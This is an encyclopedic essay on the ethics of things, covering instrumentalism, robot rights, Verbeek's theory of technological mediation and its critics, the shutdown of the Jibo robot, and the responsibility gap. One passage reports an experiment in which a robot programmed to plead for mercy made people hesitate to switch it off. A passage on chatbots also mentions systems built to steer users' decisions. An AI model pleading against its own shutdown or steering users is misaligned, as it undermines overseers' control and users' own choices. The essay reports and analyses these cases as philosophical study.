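# The ethics of things: positions between treating machines as tools and granting them rights

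## Tools, rights-bearers and the positions between them

The ethics of things is a name for several philosophical views on which objects count morally although they are not persons. The objects range from jugs and speed bumps to household robots, and most are artefacts, made by people for some purpose. These views lie between two better-known positions. Instrumentalism holds that every technology is a means to human ends, so moral questions about it concern only its makers and users. Defenders of robot rights hold that some machines could or should have rights of their own. A hybrid position gives things more moral weight than instrumentalism does but less than rights would. The ethics of things can be treated as one hybrid position, but a closer look divides it into two.

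### Agents, patients and duties

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being to which others can owe something. A typical adult is both. A newborn is only a moral patient, because it can't be blamed for screaming through the night but is wronged by anyone who shakes it.

Something has moral status, and is called a moral patient, if it counts in its own right when others decide how to act. Far more things have moral relevance, which means only that they affect how people should judge an action. A rotten stair tread is morally relevant because a landlord who knew about it and did nothing behaved worse than one who could not have known. But the landlord owes the repair to the tenant, who has moral status, and not to the tread.

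The landlord's duty to fix the stair is an indirect duty, a duty about a thing that one owes to someone else. One way to recognise such a duty is to ask who could waive it. Someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants is free of the duty as soon as the neighbour says not to bother, however dry the plants. A direct duty is different. Most people think they owe it to a dog not to kick it, and the owner's permission changes nothing. (Immanuel Kant disagreed, and took cruelty to animals to be wrong because of what it does to people.)

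### The case for tools and the case for rights

Martin Heidegger gave instrumentalism its standard formulation in *The Question Concerning Technology*. He remarked that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is: a means to an end, and a human activity. The answers belong together because people set ends and find the means to them. David Gunkel, in *The Rights of Machines*, takes this "instrumental and anthropological definition" as the default from which any talk of machine rights has to start. Heidegger accepted the definition as correct but did not think it the last word, since he held that a correct definition can still fall short of the truth.

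Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who criticises the view, calls it the most widely accepted one and traces it to the common-sense idea that technologies are tools ready for their users. A tool in this sense is neutral. A corkscrew is good if it draws corks, and only the person using it can be judged for opening the bottle. The same applies to sophisticated technologies. Deborah Johnson, who wrote a leading textbook of computer ethics, argues that computer systems will remain products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions however independently they come to behave.

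Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, turned this into advice for engineers. Robots, Bryson wrote in 2010, "should be built, marketed and considered legally as slaves, not companion peers". The argument behind this harsh wording is about property. People design, manufacture, own and operate robots, which exist only because people decided to make them. People also set a robot's goals, either directly or by choosing how it will acquire its intelligence. Responsibility for a robot therefore stays entirely with people, and Bryson wants robots built and sold in a way that makes this clear.

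The "should" in Bryson's thesis is a recommendation about what to build, and it does not depend on showing that no machine could ever have a mind. Someone convinced that a suffering robot is possible could still accept the thesis and conclude that nobody should make one.

The case for robot rights usually starts by distinguishing persons from human beings. Corporations are legal persons, and the philosopher Peter Singer has pointed out that there could be a person who is not a member of our species. If so, being a machine does not by itself rule out having rights, and the question becomes what would qualify a machine for them. Many philosophers answer with consciousness. Others borrow from animal ethics, where Jeremy Bentham asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. By that test, a machine that could suffer would have the same sort of claim as a mouse.

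Gunkel explains why it is hard to apply that argument to any actual machine. Consciousness has no settled definition, and nobody has a way to observe it in another being. Simroid, a robot for training dentists, cries out when students "hurt" it, but the cry doesn't show whether it feels pain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that no one can make a computer that feels pain, because no one can decide what pain is. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen noticed a moral problem as well. If the way to prove that robots have rights is to build one that feels intense pain, building it may itself be wrong.

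Mark Coeckelbergh, the best-known advocate of a relational approach, holds that moral status arises from how people live with an entity, so there is no need to search for inner properties. Gunkel cites in support an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who had people work with a robot on a task and then asked them to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot was no cleverer than a basic chatbot, but its makers had programmed it to plead for mercy, and people hesitated considerably. The experiment is good evidence of how people react to a robot but much weaker evidence of what they owe it, since people also balk at tearing up a photograph of a dead friend, and few would say they owe the photograph anything.

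### One label, two questions

Social robots are built to interact with people in human social terms. Gunkel's *Other Problems*, the abstract of a 2016 talk at Aarhus University, sorts the responses to them into three groups. Some theorists apply the instrumental theory strictly. Others argue for the rights of machines. The rest offer hybrids "with names like 'actor network theory' and the 'ethics of things'". Actor-network theory, which the sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop, attributes an action to a network in which both people and objects make a difference. Gunkel thinks all three responses fail and proposes to challenge the assumptions they share.

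The classification is convenient because it puts every position on one line, from tool to rights-bearer, but philosophers have used "ethics of things" for answers to two different questions.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, asks what things contribute to human action. His central term is mediation, the way an artefact shapes what its users perceive, choose and do. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers who do not want to slow down. Verbeek concludes that it is equally inadequate to call technologies human agents and to call ethics solely human. Lucas Introna and Silvia Benso ask what people owe to things. Introna wants people to relate to things as more than equipment for human purposes. Benso, drawing on Heidegger and Emmanuel Levinas, argues that a thing can make an ethical demand on the person who encounters it.

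An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. Verbeek takes a middle position on the first, since he holds that artefacts share in action without being agents in their own right. But his idea of mediation gives no reason to think that anyone owes a speed bump anything, so someone who accepts all of it can still agree with Bryson on the second question. For Benso, by contrast, a jug on a table can make a demand on us without doing anything.

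Even writers who treat machines as tools often accept part of what Verbeek says. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the ethics of AI systems as objects, "tools made and used by humans", from the ethics of AI systems as subjects. On objects, Müller observes that a technology always makes some uses easier, and so more frequent, and concludes that we need responsible design as well as responsible use. In the terms above, this position grants artefacts moral relevance but leaves their status open.

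So an objection to one kind of hybrid may not apply to the other at all. For instance, the worry that shared agency lets guilty people escape blame is serious for anyone who spreads responsibility over people and machines, but it doesn't apply to Benso's claim, which is not about blame.

### Jibo

The household robot Jibo is a useful test, partly because its maker advertised it as a thing in the middle. The company's July 2014 video showed a car, a house and a toothbrush, which it called "your things", then a family photograph to represent the things that matter, and placed Jibo "somewhere in between". HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) replays another promotional passage, in which the founder, Cynthia Breazeal of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asks what it would be like if technology helped "like a partner rather than simply being a tool".

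Jibo was an eleven-inch plastic robot with a screen for a face and no arms or legs. It recognised people, swivelled to greet them, told jokes and danced. According to The Verge's *They welcomed a robot into their family, now they’re mourning its death*, from June 2019, customers ordered around 6,000 units in the first crowdfunding sale, and total funding passed $70 million. The first robots shipped in September 2017 and went on general sale a month later for $899. By then Amazon and Google were selling speakers that did more for far less. Rich Sadowsky, the company's former head of security, told Xconomy in *Jibo’s Last Dance, and the Social Robot’s Hope for the Afterlife*, "We got cute, and we were on the way to useful." The company closed in November 2018 and sold its assets to SQN Venture Partners, an investment firm.

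In March 2019 some owners found a new menu item called "Goodbye". When they pressed it, the robot said its servers would soon be shut down, thanked them "very, very much for having me around", and danced. Former employees had written the scene over a weekend the previous summer. Hundreds of robots may have received the update before word came that the decision was not final. Sadowsky told Xconomy that the update was then withdrawn.

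The servers had still not been switched off by that June, and in 2020 NTT Disruption bought the rights to Jibo. The Verge's *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die* reported that July that the company's president had promised to keep existing robots working. Jibo seems to have shut down in 2023, about four years after its owners mourned it. Bartneck's blog post *Jibo is dead (again)* (2024) says that NTT Disruption closed that year "and with it Jibo", but gives no exact date for the servers.

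Jibo's owners did mourn the robot, though. Sammy Stuard, a grandfather in Tennessee, told The Verge that he had explained servers and financial stress to his eight-year-old granddaughter. She then wrote to the company that with enough money she would have saved it, and she asked whether the family would put Jibo in a box and bury him. Joe Nusbaum felt a twinge when he left the robot alone for the day, "even though I know that makes no sense". In WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*, Christal White of Texas, who had planned to banish Jibo to the guest bedroom, compared it to a husband's annoying dog that turns out to have been loved all along. In WIRED's *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*, a reviewer felt that "I owed him a little hospice" despite knowing that the robot was not sentient.

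Reporters sought these people out, and several were active in a Facebook group of about 600 fans, so they reveal little about the typical buyer. But they were not the only ones to use the language of grief. In *Death of a Robot* (2020), Carter and colleagues collected Twitter reactions to the loss of people, animals, objects and robots, including Jibo. They removed the identifying details and asked participants what each message was about. Participants judged most of the messages to be about humans.

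An instrumentalist could say a lot about turning off the servers, but all of it would be about people. By the WIRED reviewer's account, the company never emailed its customers to say that it was closing, and the last message the reviewer could find, from July 2018, advertised a discount. Buyers had a claim to notice and to their personal data. The granddaughter's distress also counts as a harm to her, and following Bryson's advice about marketing would have helped prevent it. But on this view the feeling of owing Jibo a hospice is an understandable mistake, because SQN could have cut the servers on the day it bought them without wronging the robot, just as a phone company can disconnect a phone without wronging the phone.

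Many people reason this way without any theory. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) reports what participants thought about requiring a company to keep Moxie, a later robot for children, in service after its shutdown. Those against it said that a business is a business, that children need other children, or that everyone has to face losses in life. None of these reasons is about anything the robot might lose.

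Defenders of robot rights can disagree about whether switching off Jibo wronged it. Those who base rights on consciousness or suffering have to ask whether Jibo had either, and even owners who grieved for it did not claim that it did. These defenders would conclude that the switch-off wronged no robot, and they disagree with Bryson about some future machine. Those who base rights on relationships can say that Jibo itself had a claim to keep running, which an owner's finances would not automatically override.

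It is then unclear what held the claim. The plastic body would have survived on a shelf. NTT Disruption's president told The Verge of plans for a "digital twin" on smartphones that would preserve the persona and the character. In March 2024, MIT Media Lab's *Jibo Community Social Robot Research Platform @Scale* (2024) was still offering to lend Jibos to researchers. People's relationships with the robots also differed from house to house. Kenneth Williams had just lost a job when his Jibo arrived, and he talked to it every day for a year. He owned two other companion robots, a Vector and an Aibo, but had opened neither. If status comes from how people live with a thing, only the Jibo on Williams's desk had any, regardless of what was inside the three robots.

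## How artefacts shape what people see, choose and do

The idea of mediation owes much to Bruno Latour, who worked on it using examples from ordinary hardware. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), he discusses at length the door of a research building in Paris. A wall keeps out both the cold and the staff, and a hole in the wall lets in both. A hinged door solves the problem only if people shut it, and they often don't. The institute could try to train every visitor, or it could pay a porter, who would need daily supervision and might still fall asleep. It could also fit an automatic door-closer, so that visitors no longer had to shut the door themselves. Latour calls handing over a task in this way delegation. He suggests working out how much a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering the building would have to knock a hole in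 the wall and brick it up again.

Delegation also puts new demands on people. A closer with a strong spring slams the door, so people have to go through quickly and keep their distance from whoever is in front. Regular users learn to do this, but visitors can get hit in the nose. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it still takes a little effort from everyone who opens the door and uses it to shut the door again. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes on its users "prescription", a term he takes from Madeleine Akrich, another sociologist of technology. The device continues to impose this behaviour even though the engineer who designed it may have left long ago.

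Latour's *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999) adds the example of the speed bump, or "sleeping policeman". Where a campus road has a sign with an instruction to slow down for the students' sake, drivers have a moral reason to do so. With a speed bump, they also have the reason that they could damage their suspension. Traffic slows either way, so a bump can make a street safer without making any driver a better person. Latour accepts that a driver who slows only for the bump has shown no concern for anybody, since he describes the driver as falling back from morality to force.

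### The man and the gun

Latour calls the role that an artefact sets out for its user a script, and his best-known example is the gun. Gun control campaigners say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people, and that a gun only carries out what its owner already wanted. Latour thinks both slogans treat the person and the gun as if each had a fixed character before the person picked up the gun.

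Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone and picks up a gun. He may do what he intended, in which case the gun was a tool. Or the gun's function may determine what he does. Latour thinks a third outcome is more common, in which the man forms a new goal. He wanted only to injure, but now that he is armed he wants to kill. Latour concludes that the one who acts is then "someone else", a citizen-gun. The gun has changed too, from a thing in a drawer to a weapon aimed at a person.

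Holding a gun can plausibly change what someone wants, but that is a claim for psychologists to test, and Latour supports it with a story and no data. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the person and the gun together make a new actor. Inheriting money also changes what people want, and nobody treats a woman and her inheritance as a new actor. Latour needs a further premise, that an actor is nothing more than what its associations make it. He holds this view (he is happy to define people by what they have and what they do with it), but the gun example assumes it and so can't be evidence for it. F. Allan Hanson holds a similar view about deeds in general, and counts the whole combination of people and things as the doer.

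Latour's case is stronger for actions that nobody could perform alone. He prefers to say that airlines fly, rather than that a man has flown somewhere, as newspapers report, because flying takes airports, launch pads and ticket counters. He also explains why people overlook most of this equipment. A lecturer doesn't think about the overhead projector until it breaks down and repairers open it up to find a dozen parts, each with its own function. Once it is repaired, people see it as a single object again and stop noticing it.

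### Verbeek on ultrasound

Verbeek shares much of this but pays more attention to perception. He adopts the American philosopher Don Ihde's idea that people mostly deal with the world through devices, from spectacles to cars, and that each device amplifies some features of the world and reduces others. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, illustrate this with a thermal camera, which shows where a house is losing heat but not the colour of its front door. Some devices, such as radio telescopes, detect radiation that no eye can see, so astronomers have no unaided view to compare with the translated image.

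Devices also affect action by inviting some behaviour and inhibiting other behaviour. Ihde pointed out that writing with a fountain pen is slow, which gives the writer time to think about each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to change the words afterwards. FutureLearn's *Can there be ethics in things?*, a course page on Verbeek's theory, distinguishes direct effects on behaviour from indirect ones that work through perception. The coin lock on a shopping trolley has a direct effect, because people return the trolley to get their coin back. Ultrasound has an indirect effect, because it changes what people see and therefore what they think they are deciding about.

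*Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek 2008) describes the two routine scans that Dutch clinics offered at the time. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the fold at the back of the fetus's neck, which doctors used, usually with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. In the second, at twenty weeks, clinics examined the whole body for defects. Dutch law then allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

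According to Verbeek, an eleven-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. The picture also leaves out the mother, so the fetus seems to float in empty space, as if it had already left her body. Parents who can see its sex may start calling it by its name. In Verbeek's terms, the scan presents the fetus as a person. It also presents the fetus as a patient, because the software turns its body into measurements that indicate the risk of particular diseases.

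The scan also changes the parents' relationships with the fetus and with each other. A pregnant woman used to know more about the fetus than anyone else, but now clinic staff know more. Once people see the fetus as a separate being, they may start to see her as its possibly harmful environment and think her habits need watching. Fathers tend to feel more involved. They also find it easier to get a few hours off for a scan than for a midwife appointment, because employers regard a scan as a medical matter.

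For Verbeek, the most important effect of ultrasound is that it makes the parents decision-makers. A congenital condition that used to be a matter of fate becomes something they could have prevented by ending the pregnancy. Declining the scan is now a choice too, and other people may call it irresponsible. Even a couple who only want to know the due date will find it hard not to study the practitioner's face for signs of a problem. The scan does not determine what the parents will do. A diagnosis may lead them to consider abortion, while the picture may make them feel more attached to the fetus, which is why campaigners against abortion use such pictures.

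Verbeek's evidence that scans change decisions is weaker than his evidence that they change experiences. He reports that the follow-up test, amniocentesis, carried about a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage, and infers that many parents cared more about excluding Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child. This inference is hasty, because parents who have just heard that their own risk of Down's syndrome is high may accept the test after comparing that risk with the risk of miscarriage, and someone with the same values but a lower estimate would refuse it. He also cites a newspaper report for his claim that the twenty-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip.

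The case also combines two effects that could occur separately. A blood test that returned a single number would make parents decision-makers, as a scan does, but it would not give them a picture to keep in the baby album. The information creates the choice, while the enlarged and isolated picture affects how the parents feel about what they are choosing. A clinic could change the picture without withholding the information. Verbeek would probably welcome the distinction, since he wants designers to think about such effects.

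### Do things share in moral agency?

Verbeek drew a stronger conclusion from such cases, and Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn, two philosophers then at Eindhoven, tried to work out what the argument for it was. Peterson and Spahn admit that Verbeek never says how his claims support one another. They arrange them as three premises:

1. Artefacts actively help to shape how people perceive, act and exist.
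2. Humans and technologies no longer have a separate existence.
3. Technologies have intentionality.

The conclusion is that moral agency "is distributed over both humans and technological artefacts". In philosophy, intentionality usually means the way a mind is directed at something, as a fear is always a fear of something, but it can also mean having intentions to act.

Peterson and Spahn object to the word "actively" in the first premise. They agree that technologies have large effects on people, including some that nobody foresaw, but argue that having an effect doesn't make a technology active. In their view, the active party is the designer who decides to make it or the company that decides to sell it. They add that a thermal camera changes how we see a house but not the house itself.

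Peterson and Spahn consider several readings of the second premise, that people and technology have no separate existence. Taken literally it is false, because a solar-powered satellite would go on orbiting for decades if everyone on Earth died. It could mean that satellite technology includes knowing how to run satilletes, which would die with us, but our knowledge of Saturn would die with us too, and nobody concludes that people and Saturn have no separate existence. The most promising reading is that technology helps to determine what counts as a person and what counts as an object, as ultrasound does with the fetus. Peterson and Spahn reply that this confuses where our beliefs come from with whether they are true. Many people's moral opinions depend partly on what the Pope says, but those people and the Pope still exist separately.

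Peterson and Spahn think the third premise is the weakest. Verbeek had said that writing tools have an intentionality because they promote a certain way of writing. Peterson and Spahn answer that a man-made path through an Alpine valley promotes a certain way of walking, but it would be a mistake to credit the path with intentionality. They add that the premise gets no support from the fact that people often use inventions in ways their inventors never planned. The telephone began as a device for the hard of hearing, and its later history shows only that people found another use for it.

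Verbeek answered his critics in "Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology", a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). He names a later piece that Peterson wrote alone, which uses the example of a mountain instead of the path, but much of his reply also applies to the joint article. Verbeek reports that at almost every lecture someone asked whether he really thought we should blame cars for traffic accidents. He doesn't. He claims that technologies are involved in moral agency, but denies that they are moral agents in themselves.

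Verbeek returns to ultrasound to answer the complaint that only designers are active. Nobody developed it to change how people decide about abortion, yet it did, so the intentions of designers and users can't explain everything it does. On separate existence, he now says he wants to keep the distinction between humans and things and give up only their "radical separation". On intentionality, he points to the Latin *intendere*, which he translates as giving direction. Technologies give direction to what people perceive and do, and to that extent they are part of the explanation of how people come to have their intentions.

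The first of these replies is the best, because it would be odd to describe the consequences of ultrasound as something its inventors did. But Peterson and Spahn had granted that technologies have unforeseen effects, and passive things can have such effects too, as when someone slips on ice. In the reply about separation, Verbeek gives up the sentence that Peterson and Spahn attacked. His reply about intentionality does not answer their example of the Alpine path, which literally gives direction to walkers. If giving direction is all that intentionality requires, paths and mountains have it too. If it requires more, Verbeek has not shown that a scanner has it.

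In the same chapter, Verbeek discusses a patient with Parkinson's disease, described in a Dutch journal in 2004, whose doctors had implanted an electrode in his brain. His symptoms improved greatly, but he began having affairs and spending too much money. He was not really aware of the change until doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. While it was off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and others could protect him from himself. Verbeek regards the man's intentions while the device was running as those of a hybrid, half human and half technology.

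In this case the technology does affect the intentions themselves. But a drug or a brain tumour can also make someone reckless, and people then usually ask whether the patient is still fully responsible, without treating the tumour as part of an agent. The hospital arrangement fits that approach better than the idea of a hybrid agent. The man decided in one state how to live in the other, and it is hard to describe that decision without treating him as the same person throughout.

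Verbeek has shown that people often can't explain their moral choices without mentioning the equipment involved, but this means the equipment shares in making those choices only if "moral agency" covers everything that contributes to a choice. He is prepared to redefine the term, and says that humans don't have moral agency on their own either. The philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers object, in their chapter of Kroes and Verbeek, that this loses a useful concept and gains nothing. Moral agents can reason about what they ought to do, and picking up a pistol doesn't give that ability to the pistol or to the pair of man and pistol. We imprison the murderer, not the gun. Verbeek replies that he never wanted to blame the gun, which is fair, but it leaves the human as the only part of the hybrid that anyone can hold to account.

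### Weaker claims

Illies and Meijers still think that artefacts matter morally, and they explain how by looking at the options people have rather than the actions they take. They define an action scheme as the set of actions available to someone in a given situation, each with a certain attractiveness. Artefacts change which actions are in the set and how attractive each one is. A mobile phone, for example, lets a man walking in the Black Forest call his wife in Utrecht. A speed bump makes driving fast less attractive, though the driver can still do it.

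How much a speed bump discourages fast driving depends on the driver. Illies and Meijers imagine a doctor who is late for a night shift and has just quarrelled with her husband. She brakes if she wants to spare the car, but if she is angry enough and the car is his pride and joy, the bump gives her a reason to accelerate. They divide the influences on a person's repertoire of possible actions into physical, social and intentional ones, the last being the person's beliefs, desires and memories. These interact, which is why designers so often guess wrong about what people will do. Energy-saving bulbs were supposed to cut consumption, but they made it cheap to leave the light on, so many people left it on for longer. We can explain this without attributing any kind of agency to the bulb.

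They conclude that people have a second-order responsibility for how they affect other people's options, besides the ordinary responsibility for their own actions. A doctor who makes an ultrasound image is responsible for how well she makes it. She and the engineers who built the scanner also have some responsibility for giving the parents a choice to make. The parents remain fully responsible for what they choose.

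Claims of this sort need evidence about how large the influence is, and the evidence for buildings is disputed. The architect Oscar Newman found more crime in New York's high-rise blocks than in its lower buildings, and suggested that residents of the lower buildings felt more responsible for their surroundings. Alice Coleman later argued that urban structures strongly influence behaviour, but Bill Hillier and others replied that many of her results were statistical artefacts, and that the same buildings might have suited different residents well. Illies and Meijers mention this dispute, but their framework doesn't settle it. An architect can use the framework to decide which questions to ask about a corridor, but needs research to answer them.

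Peterson and Spahn reject the framework because they think that only actions, not the sets of options people choose from, can be morally better or worse. In an earlier article, Illies and Meijers had suggested that it might be better, other things being equal, for people to have more options. Peterson and Spahn reply that it would obviously not have been an improvement if the Nazis had had a second, slightly crueller poison gas to choose from. A revised principle, on which a situation improves when it gains a morally good option, handles this case better, but they reject that too. They can't see how inventing a source of safe, clean energy would make anything better if everyone knew for certain that it would never be used.

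Their first example refutes the simple principle, but the second is less convincing. If a hotel installs fire escapes and there is never a fire, most people would still say that the hotel is better for having them, and that a guest who ignores the fire escape and jumps has made a worse choice than one who had no other way out. Peterson and Spahn can say that installing the fire escapes was a good action, and they accept that giving people morally attractive options is praiseworthy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how to classify the value, which Illies and Meijers assign to the options and their critics assign to the act of providing them.

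The Dutch philosopher Philip Brey prefers to replace talk of agency with a plainer term. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) calls anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour a moral factor. The term covers people, animals, artefacts and natural objects. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump and a traffic officer are both intentional factors in safe driving, while a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental one. Some factors affect moral outcomes without changing anyone's behaviour. For example, a network that hands out extra bandwidth at random is less fair to its users than one that gives them equal shares.

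Brey withholds the word "agent" from artefacts for a practical reason. If a traffic officer waves cars through too fast, someone can argue with her, appeal to her conscience or threaten to report her, whereas a speed bump that is too low can only be rebuilt. Calling both of them agents would hide this difference. Brey also rejects the idea, which he finds in Johnson and Thomas Powers, that artefacts have intentional states. Cars slow down at the bump because traffic planners intended them to, not because the bump has intentions.

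Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, defends a narrow version of the neutrality of technology in Kroes and Verbeek, arguing that artefacts do not have or contain values. For Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and a bridge cannot endorse anything. He discusses Langdon Winner's story, which historians dispute, that the planner Robert Moses had overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses in order to keep poorer New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt asks where in the bridge we would find Moses's prejudice. The drawings give a height for the overpass and a depth for the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call one number a value and the other not. He adds that so many people make so many decisions about any artefact that, even if it did contain values, no one could say whose they were.

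Pitt's demand to be shown the value in an artefact is too strict. Words have meanings and corkscrews have a purpose, though nobody can point to the meaning in the ink or the purpose in the steel. His point that many people have a hand in making an artefact is better, but many people also have a hand in a law, and courts still ask what it was for. Even if Pitt is right about values, a bridge too low for buses affects who gets to the beach, whatever Moses felt about the passengers.

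Peterson and Spahn reject what they call the Strong Neutrality Thesis, which holds that artefacts are never moral agents, are never morally responsible, and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. Their Weak Neutrality Thesis keeps the first two claims and drops the third. For example, a terrorist presses a red button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, those people die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. Anyone who gives consequences some weight has to judge the two cases differently, and the only difference between them is an artefact, the bomb. One could still insist that the terrorist acted equally wrongly in both cases, since the intention was the same.

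### Storms and volcanoes

Peterson and Spahn argue against Illies and Meijers that if artefacts are morally relevant because they alter what people can do, then so are many other things, including the weather. Their example is a voyage from Syracuse to Athens. A carbon-fibre yacht improves the sailor's options by making the trip faster, but a storm worsens them, and a volcano that creates a new island along the route changes them again.

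Illies and Meijers concede that natural events can be as unpredictable and hard to control as new technology. They reply that people can be responsible only for events that have some link to intentional action. Although nobody is responsible for an earthquake, people are responsible for designing a nuclear power station that leaves its operators with no good options when an earthquake strikes.

This is correct, but the difference it identifies lies in the people. A storm is still morally relevant, since a ferry captain who sails into a forecast gale does something worse than one who sails into a calm. Brey's terms don't separate artefacts from natural objects either. His class of moral factors includes natural objects, and the effect of ultrasound on abortion decisions would count as accidental, like that of the pothole, because no designer or user intended it. Things other than technology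 can also turn fate into choice. During an epidemic, visiting one's grandmother becomes a moral decision, though nobody designed the virus to make it one.

So artefacts and storms are both morally relevant, but somebody made the artefact for a purpose and could have made it differently, or not at all. For that reason an artefact can be badly designed, and people can demand a better one. An instrumentalist can accept all of this. It is consistent with Johnson's view that computer systems remain products of human decisions, though it adds to the decisions people must answer for. To support a hybrid position, mediation would have to give things more than moral relevance. The argument from mediation to shared agency was supposed to show that it does, but that argument fails.

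### Chatbots and Jibo

Conversational AI fits the theory of mediation easily, though in one respect it is hard to place within the distinctions that Verbeek's critics rely on. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to confront a brother about an unpaid loan gets an ordered set of considerations and perhaps a draft message. The choice and order of considerations make some aspects of the quarrel prominent and leave others out, much as the thermal camera does with the house. The draft changes the action scheme, since sending a ready-made message is easier than writing one. It also removes the slowness that, with Ihde's fountain pen, gave the writer time to think over the sentence.

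Verbeek's chapter also distinguishes intentions that a technology mediates from intentions that it induces. His example of the second kind is a "persuasive mirror", a screen with a camera that shows people how they will look if they keep living as they do now. A chatbot can mediate or induce intentions, depending on whether its developers built it to inform the user's decision or to steer it, though the words on the screen could be the same in both cases.

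Chatbots complicate Brey's contrast between the officer we can argue with and the speed bump we can only rebuild, because a user can argue with a chatbot and it will often change its answer. Brey foresaw something like this in 2014, when he allowed that future systems might be capable enough of moral deliberation to resemble human agents, though he expected them to lack other features that full agency requires. Illies and Meijers likewise left open whether some machines might one day need their own concept of agency. Their arguments against agency for pistols and light bulbs therefore don't settle the matter for every machine. But if a chatbot did turn out to be an agent, it would be because of what it can do, not because it mediates, since a speed bump mediates just as much.

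Jibo was a much simpler machine, and mediation explains a good deal about it. People usually answer when a robot greets them. In Latour's terms the greeting is a script, and Kenneth Williams followed it for a year. The greeting also made some actions less attractive than they would be with a toaster, which helps to explain the twinge Joe Nusbaum felt on leaving the house. The farewell message thanked the owners for having Jibo around, and so presented the end of a server contract as a parting between friends. The employees who wrote the message may only have wanted to be kind, but on Illies and Meijers's view they and the designers have some responsibility for the position it put the owners in, including the eight-year-old who wrote to the company.

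None of this gives anyone a duty to Jibo, any more than to a speed bump. To argue from mediation to such a duty, one would need a reason to think that things can go well or badly for the robot itself, or that a thing can have a claim on people even if nothing can go well or badly for it. Verbeek's theory doesn't provide a reason to think either.

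## Responsibility shared between people and machines

Even if artefacts don't share in moral agency, they can make it hard to say who should answer for a harm. When a machine does something that nobody told it to do and nobody could have predicted, philosophers call this difficulty the responsibility gap. When so many people contributed to an accident that each can blame someone else, they call it the problem of many hands. A few philosophers have concluded that responsibility must belong to the people and the machine together.

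### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control here means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. This rule normally determines who is responsible for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and anyone who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it works as described. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

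Sometimes nobody is responsible. Radio signals take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so we would not blame a technician on Earth who steers a rover into a hole during a sandstorm, and society bears the loss. Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself and learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If this rover falls into a hole, no technician gave it a bad command, and its programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on things it had learned on Mars.

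Matthias expects such cases to become common, because designers have been giving up control step by step. A programmer who writes every line of code can find and fix a mistake, but a neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that keeps learning while in use also has to try things out, so it is bound to make errors. In one example, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for actions they could not sufficiently control, and he does not think we can realistically do without such machines. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, agreed that nobody could be responsible for what the weapons did, but concluded that it is wrong to use them.

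The robot dog shows a weakness in Matthias's argument. The maker could not have predicted the gallop, but anyone who sells a machine that changes its own gait, for use in homes with toddlers, can foresee that it might hit a child and can limit its speed. Matthias concedes something similar in a note about a lift that learns, whose manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. People who cannot control what a machine does at a given moment can still control whether it goes on sale and with what limits. The gap that remains covers cases in which everyone took reasonable care. As with the loss of the first rover, nobody is at fault in these cases, and the question is who should bear the cost.

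### Many hands

The problem of many hands can arise without machine learning. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, lists the questions people ask after an accident: whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions explained how to use the thing, and whether the users followed them. Different people have to answer each question. A ship can sink even if everyone on board made only a small mistake. Willem Wagenaar and a colleague studied 100 shipping accidents in the 1980s and found that the causes were so numerous, and the information so scattered, that the people involved could rarely have foreseen what happened.

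When many people contribute to an outcome, investigators may still be able to work out who did what, and good records make this easier. In the cases that worry Matthias, they could have a complete record and still find nobody to blame.

### Hanson's extended agency

Hanson (2009), an anthropologist, proposes in *Beyond the Skin Bag* to change our idea of who acts. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, he argues, the doer is the combination of the student, the database, the hardware and the software, because the student could not have done it without them. Most of us would say that the student did it. In a later chapter in Kroes and Verbeek, he renames the view "composite agency" and adds that the deed defines the doer. On this view, a blind man reading Braille and the same man walking down the street with a cane are two different doers, because each activity needs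 different things.

Hanson argues against moral individualism, the view that only individual human beings act and so only they can be responsible. Both sides agree that responsibility for an act lies with whoever did it. Suppose two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. The individualist holds only the two conspirators responsible, while Hanson holds the conspirators and the car responsible as a whole.

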